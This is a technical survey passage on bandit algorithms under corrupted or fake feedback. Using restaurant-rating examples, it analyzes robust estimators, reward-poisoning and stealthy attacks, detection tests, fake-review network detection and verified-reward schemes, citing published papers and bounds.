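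That guarantee is weaker than sublinear regret. If the best arm's mean is 0.8, a ratio of 0.99 allows a loss of 8,000 in a million rounds, and the allowed loss grows in proportion to $T$ even if nobody attacks.

The softmax rule is a standard smoothed response that pulls each arm with probability proportional to $\exp(\hat\mu_i/\tau)$. With $\tau = 0.1$ and accurate averages, it recommends restaurant 1 in 71 percent of rounds and restaurant 3 in 4 percent. It loses about 36,500 in a million rounds, compared with 410 for UCB. But the attacker can't make it stop pulling an arm. Even if restaurants 1 and 2 both average zero, the rule recommends each of them about 6,600 times in a million rounds. To keep their averages at zero, the attacker has to overwrite all of those ratings, changing them by a total of about 10,000 instead of 186. That total grows in proportion to $T$, so the attack no longer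 counts as successful. A smaller $\tau$ would reduce the loss, but it would also reduce the corruption the attack requires.

### Do the guarantees cover injected records?

In both models, each false reward comes from a round in which the learner pulls an arm. If an adversary instead injects records of pulls that never happened, whether a guarantee still covers them depends on how the guarantee works.

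The allowance of $C/N_i$ covers fake ratings if $C$ is at least $C^F$, the summed distance between the fake ratings and the true means. The fake ratings then can't move the average of an arm with $N_i$ records by more than $C/N_i$, whether they replace genuine ratings or add to them. The owner of restaurant 3 could defeat plain UCB with 254 fake one-star ratings, for which $C^F$ is about 190, so setting $C$ to 200 would be just enough to cover the attack.

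BARBAR's guarantee doesn't cover injected records, because they skip the random draw that dilutes corruption. In epoch 8, the learner plans about $11\lambda$ pulls of restaurant 3 out of about $16{,}500\lambda$ in total. If it accepts $4.5\lambda$ fake five-star ratings of restaurant 3, the estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Restaurant 3 then gets more than 99 percent of epoch 9, which makes up about three quarters of all rounds played by the end of that epoch. To get the same effect in the corruption model, the adversary would have to raise restaurant 3's rating by 0.4 in every round of epoch 8, using about $6{,}600\lambda$ of corruption. The number of fake ratings needed depends on $T$ only through $\lambda$, which hardly grows as $T$ increases.

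But fake one-star ratings of restaurant 1 would have no effect on BARBAR if they didn't use up any rounds. The learner divides the total reward by the planned number of pulls, and a one-star rating, which counts as a reward of zero, changes neither number. Fake praise therefore works better than suppression here, which is the opposite of the usual advice for attackers.

A learner can restore the guarantee by accepting feedback only for pulls it made, so that a fake reviewer has to rate whatever restaurant the app recommends. A reviewer who plans to leave one star for restaurants 1 and 2 and five for restaurant 3 has in effect fixed a false rating for every restaurant before the pull. This attacker is therefore outside the attack model, even though the reviewer sees the recommendation before rating. Each fake visit uses up one round whichever restaurant comes up, so $C$ is at most the number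 of fake visits. With 500 fake visits, BARBAT or Tsallis-INF would lose at most order 500 more than without them.

The rule doesn't help against an employee or intruder who edits ratings after the learner has pulled an arm. That person can wait for the pulls that matter and edit only those ratings, so only the weaker guarantees of the attack model apply.

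## What can a learner guarantee when a fraction of the feedback is false?

A cap on the total change suits an intruder with restricted access, but not a platform on which, say, one user in twenty is fake. There the number of false ratings grows with the number of rounds, so $C$ grows too, and regret of order $C$ means a loss in every round. *Contamination models* limit the share of false observations instead, and a false value may be of any size. The basic version comes from a 1964 paper by the statistician Peter Huber. Each observation is false with probability $\varepsilon$ and genuine otherwise. (This $\varepsilon$ has nothing to do with the exploration probability in ε-greedy.)

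The model fits fake users who respond only when the app shows them an item, because they turn up at random among the genuine users. It also covers careless responses. Niss and Tewari (2019), in *What You See May Not Be What You Get*, had education in mind, where a bandit might use students' ratings to choose which explanation of a problem to show next. They cite survey research estimating that 1 to 30 percent of responses are careless, most typically 8 to 12 percent.

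### One bad value among ten

Suppose the app scores restaurants by how much each customer spends, which has no fixed maximum. Ten customers spend 14, 16, 17, 18, 19, 21, 22, 23, 24 and 26 dollars, but a missing decimal point changes the 18.00 to 1,800 in the log.

| Estimate | Genuine values | With the false 1,800 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 20.00 | 198.20 |
| Median | 20.00 | 21.50 |
| Trimmed mean (without the lowest and highest value) | 20.00 | 21.00 |

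If the false value were 1.8 billion, the median and the trimmed mean would not change. The median stays within the range of the genuine values as long as fewer than half of the values are false. The trimmed mean also stays within that range as long as it drops at least as many values from each end as there are false values.

### The error that more data cannot remove

False rewards can hide the true mean without being extreme. Suppose genuine rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 0.9, and the false tenth is spread evenly between 0.9 and 1. The learner then sees rewards spread evenly from 0 to 1. It would see the same thing if the genuine rewards were spread evenly from 0.1 to 1 and the false ones from 0 to 0.1. The true mean is 0.45 in the first case and 0.55 in the second, and the learner can't tell the two cases apart however many rewards it observes.

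*Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits* (Altschuler, Brunel and Malek, 2018) works out how far an adversary can move a median by falsifying a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the observations. If the falsified observations are picked at random, the adversary can move the median at most to the point with a share $1/(2(1-\varepsilon))$ of genuine values below it, even knowing every genuine value in advance. An adversary who chooses which observations to falsify can replace the lowest ones and move the median up to the point with a share $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ below it. For normally distributed rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the two shifts are $0.14\sigma$ and $0.25\sigma$. Sampling error shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ as the number of observations $n$ grows, but these shifts stay the same size.

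### Putting a robust estimate into UCB

The obvious defence is to run UCB with a better estimate than the average. *Corruption-Tolerant Bandit Learning* (Kapoor, Patel and Kar, 2019) uses the median. According to Niss and Tewari, its guarantee holds when rewards are normally distributed and the false values are bounded, though the learner doesn't need to know the bound.

Niss and Tewari use a trimmed mean that drops a fraction $\alpha \ge \varepsilon$ of the values at each end. For rewards between 0 and $b$, they show that after $n$ observations its error is at most

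$$\frac{\sigma}{1-2\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{4\log t}{n}} + \frac{4\alpha b}{1-2\alpha}$$

with probability at least $1-4/t^2$. The second term doesn't contain $n$. With $b = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, it is 0.041 however many ratings an arm has. Their algorithm, crUCB, pulls the arm with the highest trimmed mean plus the first term, with an upper bound $\sigma_0$ in place of $\sigma$. It can leave the second term out of the index because that term is the same for every arm and wouldn't change the ranking.

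The regret of crUCB on true rewards is at most $8\sigma_0\sqrt{KT\log T}$ plus a constant, the usual order for UCB when the gaps may be small. But this requires

$$\alpha \le \frac{\Delta}{4(\Delta+4b)},$$

where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap. For the three restaurants, that allows only 0.6 percent of the ratings to be false. With more contamination, the bound gains a term proportional to $\alpha T$.

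Niss and Tewari call the condition "quite strong" and tested well beyond it. Their simulations had five arms, rewards from 0 to 10, a gap of 1 and 1,000 rounds. These settings again put the limit at 0.6 percent, but 5 or 10 percent of the rewards were false. The contamination hardly affected crUCB, whereas Tsallis-INF got worse as contamination increased. However, every algorithm they tried did badly when all the false rewards came at the start. The guarantee doesn't cover that case because it assumes that no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of any arm's record is false at any time.

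### Why a median alone isn't enough

If rewards are falsified at random, an arm's first reward may be false. Guan, Ji and colleagues (2020) point out in *Robust Stochastic Bandit Algorithms under Probabilistic Unbounded Adversarial Attack* that this makes UCB fail even when it uses the median of each arm's rewards, because the median of one reward is that reward. If the best arm's first reward is false and hugely negative, UCB won't pull that arm again, so it never collects the genuine rewards that would correct the median.

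The remedy, med-E-UCB, forces the learner to keep exploring, so each arm has about $b\log t$ pulls by round $t$, where $b$ is now a setting of the algorithm. If an eighth of the rewards are false, the chance that at least half of an arm's first 20 rewards are false is about one in 19,000, and that chance falls exponentially with the number of pulls. A median version of ε-greedy needs no extra exploration because ε-greedy already explores at this rate.

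If $\varepsilon$ is below a threshold $s$, both algorithms have regret of order $\log T$, however large the false values are. The threshold must be small enough that the best arm's $(\tfrac12-s)$-quantile lies above every other arm's $(\tfrac12+s)$-quantile. For normally distributed rewards with a standard deviation of 0.5 and a gap of 0.1, $s$ can be almost 4 percent.

The simulations used ten arms with mean rewards of 2, 4, ..., 20 and $\sigma = 1$. The adversary attacked with probability 0.125 or 0.3, subtracting up to 1,800 from the best arm's reward or adding up to that much to another arm's. Over 100,000 rounds, only the two new algorithms had logarithmic regret. The algorithm of Kapoor and colleagues failed, although Niss and Tewari had found it could do about as well as crUCB. At the lower attack probability, one run in eight starts with a false reward for the best arm, and these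 runs are probably enough to explain the failure.

UCB with a trimmed mean also did much worse. The test put trimming at a disadvantage, because the share of values dropped at each end equalled the attack probability. By chance, roughly half of all samples contain a larger share of false values than that, and a single remaining value of around −900 dominates the average. Trimming more would probably give better results.

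Guan and colleagues also tested their algorithms on real radios choosing among five channels while a jammer attacked at random, and both algorithms settled on the best channel within 2,000 rounds. The simulations used $b = 4$, but at the lower attack probability, the version of the theorem for normal rewards requires $b$ of about 450. For the three restaurants with 1 percent false rewards, the same version would require about 280,000 pulls of every arm in a million rounds.

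### Heavy tails and Huber's estimator

Extreme values also occur without an adversary. *Bandits with heavy tail* (Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2012) introduced UCB indices built on robust estimates for rewards that are occasionally extreme. Regret is still logarithmic if the rewards have finite variance, but it is worse with heavier tails. If only the moment of order $1+u$ is finite, for some $u$ below 1, the best worst-case rate is $K^{u/(1+u)}T^{1/(1+u)}$, according to *Improved Regret Bounds for Linear Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2025). For $u = 0.5$, that is $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

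A genuine extreme value is part of the arm's true mean, so a learner with enough data can account for it. An adversary who subtracts a large amount from a fixed share of the best arm's rewards lowers the mean of what the learner observes, so even a perfect estimate of the observed mean differs from the true mean. One of the 2012 algorithms was among those that failed in the simulations with ten arms.

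*Bandits Corrupted by Nature* (2022) handles both problems together, assuming only that genuine rewards have bounded variance. It uses Huber's estimator, which penalises small deviations by their square and large ones only in proportion to their size. This limits how much any single observation can influence the estimate. The resulting algorithm has logarithmic regret, which matches the paper's lower bound when the gaps are small relative to the noise, but not when they are large. The published version (Mathieu et al., 2024) also gives a sequential form of the estimator that takes linear instead of quadratic time. *CRIMED* (2023) gives further lower and upper bounds for random corruption of any size.

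Recent work carries these estimators into harder problems. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) applies Huber's loss to arms that share features, with a guarantee in terms of total corruption. Two papers use trimmed means in Q-learning, where actions also change the situation the learner faces next. In *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025), the error of a trimmed mean of $M$ observations is of order

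$$\sigma\left(\sqrt{\varepsilon} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{M}}\right).$$

*Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) adjusts the trimming because the number of false observations is itself random.

The $\sqrt\varepsilon$ arises because so little is assumed about genuine rewards. If the learner knows only their variance $\sigma^2$, a share $\varepsilon$ of the genuine rewards could lie about $\sigma/\sqrt\varepsilon$ from the rest. These would shift the mean by about $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$, and the learner could not tell them from false ones. At 1 percent contamination the shift is $0.1\sigma$, about eight times the most that the median of normally distributed rewards can shift when a randomly chosen 1 percent are falsified.

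### When nobody can identify the best arm

Suppose users leave either one star, scored as 0, or five stars, scored as 1, and restaurants 1 and 2 have true means of 0.8 and 0.7. One user in eleven is fake, and the fakes leave one star for restaurant 1 and five for restaurant 2. Restaurant 1 then averages $0.8\times\tfrac{10}{11} = 0.727$, and restaurant 2 averages $0.7\times\tfrac{10}{11}+\tfrac1{11} = 0.727$.

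If the restaurants' true means are swapped and the fakes do the opposite, both averages are again 0.727, so the learner receives the same data in either case. Whatever it does with the data, it loses at least 0.05 per round on average in one of the two cases.

An adversary that can choose which ratings to falsify can hide the gap between the restaurants by falsifying 5 percent of them, because it can limit its changes to five-star ratings of restaurant 1 and one-star ratings of restaurant 2. Niss and Tewari give a simpler example in which the adversary falsifies only the worse arm's ratings. It must then falsify a share equal to the whole gap, here 10 percent.

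Altschuler and colleagues state the general limit for *best-arm identification*, where the learner samples until it can name the best arm and regret doesn't matter. They look for the arm with the highest median, because false values of any size make the mean impossible to estimate without further assumptions. If $m_i$ is arm $i$'s true median, $U_i$ is its unavoidable error and $*$ marks the best arm, the *effective gap* is

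$$\tilde\Delta_i = (m_* - U_*) - (m_i + U_i).$$

If the effective gap $\tilde\Delta_i$ is zero or negative for some arm, no algorithm can be sure of doing better than a coin toss, even with infinite data. If it is positive for every arm, the learner needs about $\sum_i \log(1/\delta)/\tilde\Delta_i^2$ samples, up to a small logarithmic factor, where $\delta$ is the allowed chance of error. For normal rewards with $\sigma = 0.5$ and a gap of 0.1, random contamination of 5 percent reduces the effective gap to 0.034, so the learner needs nearly nine times as many samples as it would without contamination.

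Their algorithm is active arm elimination with medians in place of averages. Several faster algorithms can't be adapted this way because they sometimes drop the best arm for one almost as good. That is harmless with clean data, but with contaminated data the unavoidable errors would add up with each replacement. Mukherjee, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Mean-based Best Arm Identification in Stochastic Bandits under Reward Contamination*, assume sub-Gaussian rewards, which lets them use means again. As the allowed chance of error shrinks, one of their two algorithms needs the fewest possible samples, up to a constant factor.

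For a gap of 0.1 and $\sigma = 0.5$, the guarantees and limits compare as follows:

| | Type of reward | Share of false rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Niss and Tewari's guarantee holds | Between 0 and 1 | Up to 0.6% |
| Guan and colleagues' guarantee holds | Normal | Below 4.0% |
| Identification fails, adversary chooses which to falsify | Normal | From 4.0% |
| | One star or five | From 5.0% |
| Identification fails, false rewards strike at random | Normal | From 7.4% |
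| | One star or five | From 9.1% |

### Do these methods help with ordinary ratings?

When every rating is one star or five, a false rating looks exactly like a genuine one, and there are no outliers to remove. Suppose an arm's recorded average is $p$. Dropping a fraction $\alpha$ of the ratings at each end removes that many ones and that many zeros, which leaves a trimmed mean of

$$\frac{p-\alpha}{1-2\alpha},$$

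as long as $p$ lies between $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$. This stretches the differences between arms, but crUCB stretches its bonus by the same factor. Apart from rounding, it therefore pulls the same arms as plain UCB with a bonus of $2\sigma\sqrt{\log t/N_i}$, and the trimming achieves nothing. It can even do harm. With $\alpha = 0.05$, advertisements that 1 percent and 4 percent of visitors click both get a trimmed mean of zero.

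The median does even worse. Restaurants 1 and 2 both have a median of five stars, so it can't separate them even if nobody cheats. Such ratings also violate the assumptions of both algorithms by Guan and colleagues.

A finer scale leaves some room for robust estimates. Suppose a restaurant's genuine ratings are half four stars and half five, and a tenth of all its ratings are fake one-star reviews. The average falls from 4.5 to 4.15, but a trimmed mean that drops the lowest and highest tenths is 4.44. Robust estimates help more when the permitted range is wide compared with the spread of genuine values. Altschuler and colleagues give the example of academic salaries between zero and a million dollars. False answers from a tenth of respondents could move the average by about 100,000 dollars, but the median by much less.

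Bounded ratings provide most of the protection, because on a scale from 0 to 1, a share $\varepsilon$ of false ratings can't move an average by more than $\varepsilon$. If 5 percent of users are fake and arrive at random, restaurant 1 still appears to average at least 0.76 and restaurant 2 at most 0.715. By the rough formula, plain UCB then loses about 1,700 over a million rounds with some 50,000 false ratings, compared with 410 without them.

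The owner of restaurant 3 needed only 254 fake ratings to defeat the same algorithm. They made up 0.025 percent of all feedback, but more than 99 percent of each competitor's ratings when UCB stopped choosing it. A platform that knows only the overall share of fake accounts therefore can't rely on these guarantees unless it also prevents those accounts from choosing what they rate and when.

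## Can false feedback be detected or checked?

A platform can look for false feedback and remove it instead of tolerating it. It can examine the ratings or the accounts that sent them, and it can pay for some ratings that nobody could have falsified.

### A test for changed rewards

Wang, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, build a test from the confidence radius $\beta(N)$ that the attack papers use. All of an arm's genuine rewards come from one distribution, so after $N$ rewards its average should lie within $\beta(N)$ of the same fixed number, the true mean. After every pull, the learner computes the interval

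$$\left(\hat\mu_i(t) - \beta(N_i(t)),\ \hat\mu_i(t) + \beta(N_i(t))\right)$$

and declares an attack as soon as one arm's intervals have no point in common. If nobody interferes, the chance of a false alarm over the whole run is at most $\delta$.

This test detects the attack by Jun and colleagues almost at once. In the earlier example, restaurant 1's first rating was a genuine five stars, giving an interval from $-0.63$ to 2.63. The altered second rating lowered the average to $-3.25$, with an interval from $-4.54$ to $-1.96$. The intervals don't overlap, so the test detects the attack at the second rating. The test allows an average to fall by at most $\beta(1)+\beta(2)$ between the first and second rewards, but the attack starts by pushing competitors $2\beta(1)+\Delta_0$ below the target.

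### An attack that passes the test

An arm's first reward can't fail the test, because there is nothing to compare it with. Wang and colleagues use this in a stealthy attack, which they define as one the test detects with probability at most $\delta$, the false-alarm rate. Let $r_1$ be the first reward of arm 1, the arm the learner pulls first.

- For every other competitor, the attacker lowers the first reward far below $r_1$, then subtracts the same amount from each later reward. The record looks like that of a genuine arm with a lower mean.
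- The attacker leaves $r_1$ unchanged. After each later pull of arm 1, it sets the arm's average to $r_1 - \beta(1) - \beta(N_1)$, the lowest value that the test allows.

As arm 1 collects rewards, $\beta(N_1)$ shrinks and this lowest value rises towards $r_1-\beta(1)$. The attack therefore works only if

$$r_1 - \mu_K < \beta(1).$$

With ten arms, $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, $\beta(1)$ is 0.36. If $r_1$ is 0.3 above the target's mean, the attacker can hold arm 1 at least 0.06 below the target, and UCB pulls arm 1 only about 30 times in 10,000 rounds. If $r_1$ is 0.4 above the target's mean, arm 1 always ends up looking better than the target unless the attacker triggers the alarm.

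When the condition holds, the attack succeeds with high probability against both UCB and ε-greedy, and changes the rewards by a total of order $\log T$. This total rises faster against ε-greedy as $r_1-\mu_K$ approaches $\beta(1)$. When $r_1 - \mu_K$ exceeds $\beta(1)$, any attack that escapes detection fails with high probability.

The condition is easy to meet unless the target arm is very bad. In this example $\beta(1) = 3.6\sigma$, so if the first arm's mean is $2\sigma$ above the target's and the noise is normal, the condition holds about 95 percent of the time. The other competing arms do not protect against the attack, however high their means are.

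The protection from arm 1 also depends on the attacker not changing $r_1$. The constant attack of Jun and colleagues lowers the first reward by the same amount as all the others, so the test can't detect it. If that amount is large enough, the attack succeeds, and the total change to the rewards is still of order $\log T$.

Wang and colleagues also construct an artificial learner that a stealthy attack can almost always control. It has low regret on honest data but responds to coded reward values that the attacker can supply in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Although no designer would deliberately build such a learner, it shows that low regret and this test together don't guarantee safety.

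The experiments used 10 or 30 arms with normally distributed rewards. The test detected the attack by Jun and colleagues with high probability, usually just after the learner had pulled every arm once. The stealthy attack ran to the last round, and UCB's pulls of the target arm grew in proportion to the number of rounds when $r_1-\mu_K$ was $0.8\beta(1)$. At $1.2\beta(1)$ the attack failed, as predicted. The ε-greedy runs show less about whether the attack controlled the learner, because the learner was set to explore at random for the first 5,000 of 10,000 rounds with 10 arms, and the first 15,000 of 20,000 with 30.

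### What the test misses when ratings are valid

For the three restaurants, with ratings between 0 and 1, $\beta(1)$ is 1.63, which is wider than the whole scale, so the condition for a stealthy attack always holds. The owner of restaurant 3 doesn't need the special attack. If restaurant 1 gets one genuine five-star rating and then 127 fake one-star ratings, the value 0 lies inside every interval, so there is no alarm. The attack with 254 fake ratings therefore passes the test.

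False ratings that arrive later are easier to detect. In the example with ten restaurants rated on a five-star scale, a competitor had 346 genuine ratings averaging 4 stars before the attacker added 347 one-star ratings. The test would raise the alarm at the 41st fake rating. Periodic Bounded Injection, which spreads the fake ratings over small batches, would not help the attacker, because the test uses the order of an arm's ratings and ignores the time between them. With batches of five and no genuine ratings in between, the alarm would come in the ninth batch.

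An attacker can avoid the alarm by mixing fake ratings with genuine ones in a steady proportion from the start, which keeps the average roughly constant at a false value. A stricter test might compare the whole spread of ratings and detect an unbroken run of one-star reviews. The attacker could post a mixture of one, two and three stars instead, though this takes more fake ratings for the same effect. If the mixture matches what a mediocre restaurant would receive, no test of the values alone can distinguish the attacked restaurant from a mediocre one.

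Fake praise is harder to hide because genuine ratings keep arriving for the arm it promotes. The warm-start attack on ten arms planted 82,400 top ratings for a target whose genuine ratings were one star. After deployment, about 2,200 genuine ratings would trigger the alarm, but the attack was meant to last for about 876,000 pulls. Real ratings show a similar pattern. *The Market for Fake Reviews*, a study of Amazon products, found that buying reviews was associated with a significant but short-term rise in the average rating.

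An alarm also doesn't prove that anyone cheated, since a restaurant that hires a better chef could trigger one too. Wang and colleagues don't settle how to respond to an alarm, but they mention restarting the estimates as one option. Restarting discards the false ratings along with the genuine record that made the attack detectable, so the attacker can begin again from the first new rating.

### Looking at who sent the reviews

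Some fake reviews have ordinary ratings but unusual authors. He, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting fake-review buyers using network structure*, collected about 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers were buying reviews in Facebook groups, which averaged about 16,000 members. They compared these with 2,714 competing products from the same search results.

The researchers linked two products whenever the same person had reviewed both. Honest reviews come from millions of customers, so two ordinary products rarely share many reviewers. Sellers who buy reviews draw on a much smaller pool of reviewers, so their products form tight clusters. The researchers trained a classifier on 80 percent of the products and tested it on the rest. The results below report AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen product with bought reviews higher than a randomly chosen comparison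 product. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Information used | AUC | Buyers flagged | Comparison products cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer network | 0.890 | 79.7% | 83.9% |
| Ratings, dates and other metadata | 0.874 | 74.8% | 85.8% |
| Review text | 0.857 | 55.9% | 92.9% |
| Images | 0.592 | 34.3% | 79.2% |
| All of these | 0.932 | 83.2% | 88.1% |

The network is only slightly more accurate than the metadata. Its main advantage is that it is harder to disguise. A seller can ask for different wording or spread out the dates, but can't easily find thousands of new reviewers.

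The accuracy is still too low for automatic bans. More than a third of the products in the sample were buyers. If only 5 percent of a platform's products were buyers, the full classifier would flag about 42 of the 50 buyers among 1,000 products, together with 113 others. (Some comparison products may have bought reviews unobserved, so the real error rate could be lower.)

He and colleagues also tried a version that doesn't require known buyers. They sorted about 65,000 home and kitchen products into 20 clusters. Two of the clusters together contained 3.4 percent of the products but about 70 percent of the suspected buyers. This is weaker evidence than the first test because they identified the suspects with their own classifier, which used much of the same information as the clustering.

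The most recent figures come from *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns* (Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues, 2026), a working paper that shares two authors with the 2022 study. Using only public data, its method found 92.2 percent of the recruited reviewers whom the team had observed independently. Of the 100 most suspicious bursts of reviews, 87 belonged to products seen in recruitment campaigns. On Amazon reviews up to 2023, the method places nearly one in five five-star reviews in groups that look like coordinated recruitment. That estimate is less certain, because the method may be less accurate across millions of reviews than on the 100 most suspicious bursts.

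Platforms rarely publish how well their detection works, but legal action is more visible. According to a later version of *Understanding Underground Incentivized Review Services* (2021), Amazon sued more than 10,000 moderators of Facebook groups involved in the trade in incentivized reviews, and Facebook took groups down. The researchers then surveyed 32 agents who arrange these reviews and found that the trade had adapted to the deletions.

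### Would this catch an attack on a bandit?

The sellers whom He and colleagues observed bought only praise for themselves. Most attacks on running bandits instead lower competitors' ratings, which would make the victims look suspicious. If 127 accounts each give one star to both restaurant 1 and restaurant 2, the two restaurants will have 127 reviewers in common in the network, though neither has done anything wrong. Punishing the restaurants would help the attacker, so the platform should discount the accounts instead.

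The owner could also use 254 accounts that each review only one restaurant, so the network of products would contain no suspicious links. Reviewer networks therefore force the attacker to find more accounts, but the attacker may be able to get a few hundred new ones.

Detecting fake ratings can still help after UCB has stopped recommending a restaurant, if the platform kept the individual ratings. Deleting 127 fake ratings from restaurant 1's record leaves one genuine rating and a large bonus, so UCB starts recommending the restaurant again. If the platform stored only averages and counts, it can't undo the damage this way.

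### Paying to see true rewards

Rangi and colleagues let the learner check rewards. After choosing an arm in any round, the learner can request the true reward, which the attacker can't alter. Otherwise, it receives a reward that may be false. They aim for logarithmic regret with as few checks as possible, even against an attacker who can falsify every unchecked reward.

Their simplest scheme is *Secure-ETC* (explore-then-commit). The learner checks every reward while it looks for the best arm, and stops exploring when the chance of a wrong choice is at most $1/T$. It then pulls the chosen arm for the rest of the run and ignores all further feedback, so false rewards cannot affect its choices. The expected number of checks is of order $\sum_i\log T/\Delta_i^2$, and the regret is of order $\sum_i\log T/\Delta_i$, the same as without an attacker.

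For the three restaurants, the learner can find the best arm by active arm elimination, with $\beta(N)$ as the margin of error. With $\delta$ set to one in a million for a million rounds, and averages that sit on the true means, the checks are:

| Restaurant | Gap to the best | Checked ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 | 646 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 6,748 |
| 1 | 0 | 6,748 |

The learner then makes about 14,100 checks, or 1.4 percent of the rounds, and its regret is about 870 whatever the attacker does. Over ten million rounds, it needs only about 1,000 more checks. By comparison, overwriting about 250 ratings was enough for the attacker to control plain UCB.

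Rangi and colleagues prove that a learner needs on the order of $\log T$ checks to keep its regret at order $\log T$. If it makes only about $(\log T)^{1-\alpha}$ checks for some fixed $\alpha > 0$, an attacker can push its regret above that order. An attacker with no budget limit can make all unchecked rewards identical, so the learner can distinguish the arms only by the rewards it checks.

### Secure-UCB

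In Secure-ETC there is a small chance that exploration lasts until the end of the run. Rangi and colleagues therefore offer a second scheme, *Secure-UCB*, which is meant to combine exploration with earning rewards. It pulls the arm with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_i + \sqrt{\frac{400\log T}{N_i}},$$

where both the average and the count $N_i$ include only checked rewards. It checks the new reward if

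$$N_i \le \frac{1200\log T}{\hat\Delta^2},$$

where $\hat\Delta$ is a cautious estimate of the smallest gap. This estimate is zero until the leader's interval separates from the others, so at first the learner checks everything.

Secure-UCB differs less from Secure-ETC than it appears to, because it commits to one arm the first time it skips a check. When it skips a check, it also ignores the reward, so its averages, counts and indices don't change and it must pull the same arm in every later round.

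Secure-UCB's published constants are also very large. With a smallest gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, the threshold is at least 1.66 million checks, so Secure-UCB would check every rating. Over ten million rounds, it would make roughly 3.2 million checks, compared with about 15,000 for the elimination method above. Its guarantee has the right order, but Secure-ETC is more practical.

### When the number of checks is limited

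A platform may be limited to $B$ checks. Rangi and colleagues show that an attacker with no budget limit can then cause regret of order $T\sqrt{K/B}$ on some problem. For three arms, a million rounds and 10,000 checks, this is about 17,000, ignoring a constant. The result is consistent with the success of Secure-ETC with 14,100 checks, because the hard problems have gaps of around 0.004, which are far too small for 10,000 checks to detect. If each check counts as one unit of regret, the worst-case total of checks and regret is at least of order $T^{2/3}$.

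*Secure-BARBAR* does better when the attacker's total corruption is limited to $C$ and the attacker must act before seeing the pull. It adds checks to BARBAR, the learner that estimates every arm afresh in each epoch. It checks the first $B/K$ rewards of each arm and keeps their average. In later epochs, an arm's new estimate can differ from this checked average by at most

$$\frac{\hat\Delta_i}{16} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\gamma)}{2B/K}},$$

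where $\hat\Delta_i$ is the arm's estimated gap from the previous epoch and $\gamma$ is an allowed chance of error.

With 1,000 checks per restaurant and $\gamma = 0.05$, the square root is 0.043. The checked average may also be wrong by that much, so false ratings can move an estimate by about 0.086 beyond BARBAR's usual error. That is too little to put restaurant 3 ahead of restaurant 1, however much corruption the attacker uses, but it could be enough to reverse the order of restaurants 1 and 2.

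If we ignore logarithms and the number of arms, the corruption adds regret of order $\min\{C, T/\sqrt B\}$, so the checks cap the added regret when $C$ is large. With the published constants, however, the cap is useless for the three restaurants unless $B$ exceeds about 15 billion. Much of this comes from a loose count of the epochs in the proof, and a tighter count would lower the threshold to a few thousand checks. The theorem also omits a term of up to $B$ for regret in the checked rounds, which the proof includes.

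Rangi and colleagues sketch a similar scheme for attackers who see which arm the learner pulls, but the learner must know $C$. They leave the case of unknown $C$ open.

### Where could true rewards come from?

Rangi and colleagues suggest secure communication channels and audits. A secure channel would stop an intruder from changing a rating on its way from the customer's phone to the learner. An advertising platform could audit its click records by comparing a sample with a second log that the intruder can't reach. Both methods confirm that the learner received what the user sent.

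Checking that a user bought a product doesn't help if the user lies in the review. Amazon's "Verified Purchase" tag shows that a reviewer bought the product, but a commentary in Communications of the ACM notes that sellers ask fake reviewers to buy the product first so that their reviews carry the tag. A restaurant app that accepted ratings only with a receipt would have the same problem.

When the reward is an opinion, a true reward has to come from someone the attacker can't recruit. The app could send its own diners or invite customers chosen at random from a long-established group, but their tastes would have to match those of ordinary users. At 20 dollars a meal, 14,100 checks would cost 282,000 dollars, which may be affordable for choosing among three restaurants in a large city, but not for every new restaurant. Checks are much cheaper when the reward is something the platform can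 measure itself, such as whether an order arrived on time or a customer asked for a refund.

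## What changes when arms share features or appear in ranked lists?

So far, a rating of one restaurant has given the learner no information about the others. Many recommenders describe each arm by its features, so feedback on one arm also informs the learner about similar ones. In a *linear bandit*, arm $a$ has a known feature vector $x_a$ with $d$ entries, and its true mean is the weighted sum $x_a\cdot\theta^*$. The learner estimates the unknown weights $\theta^*$ by regression on all past rewards. The standard algorithm, LinUCB, pulls the arm with the highest sum of predicted reward and uncertainty bonus.

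### Why some targets can't be promoted cheaply

Wang, Xu and Wang (2021), in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?*, found that shared features can protect a learner. Here is their example, rescaled and recast as restaurants, with a true weight of 0.25 on each feature:

| Restaurant | Spiciness | Chef's experience (decades) | True mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | 0.25 |
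| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |

Suppose the owner of restaurant 3 wants LinUCB to recommend it in nearly every round. Experience is the restaurant's only feature, so its many genuine ratings would fix the weight on experience at about 0.25. The owner can still falsify the weight on spiciness. Lowering it to −0.3 brings restaurant 1 down to 0.2 but raises restaurant 2 to 0.8. The predictions for restaurants 1 and 2 always add up to four times the prediction for restaurant 3, so at least one of them is 0.5 or higher. To lower both, the owner would have to lower the weight on experience, which also lowers restaurant 3. Keeping that weight low would require falsifying restaurant 3's own ratings in nearly every round.

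The owner of restaurant 2 does not have this problem. With weights of −0.1 on spiciness and 0.075 on experience, restaurant 2 stays at 0.25 while restaurants 1 and 3 fall to 0.05 and 0.075. Restaurants 2 and 3 are equally bad, so only their features explain the difference.

In general, the attacker looks for false weights $\theta$ that leave the target's mean unchanged and put every competitor below it:

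$$\max_{\theta}\ \epsilon \quad\text{subject to}\quad x_K\cdot\theta = x_K\cdot\theta^*,\quad x_a\cdot\theta \le x_K\cdot\theta-\epsilon \ \text{ for every competitor } a,\quad \|\theta\|\le 1 .$$

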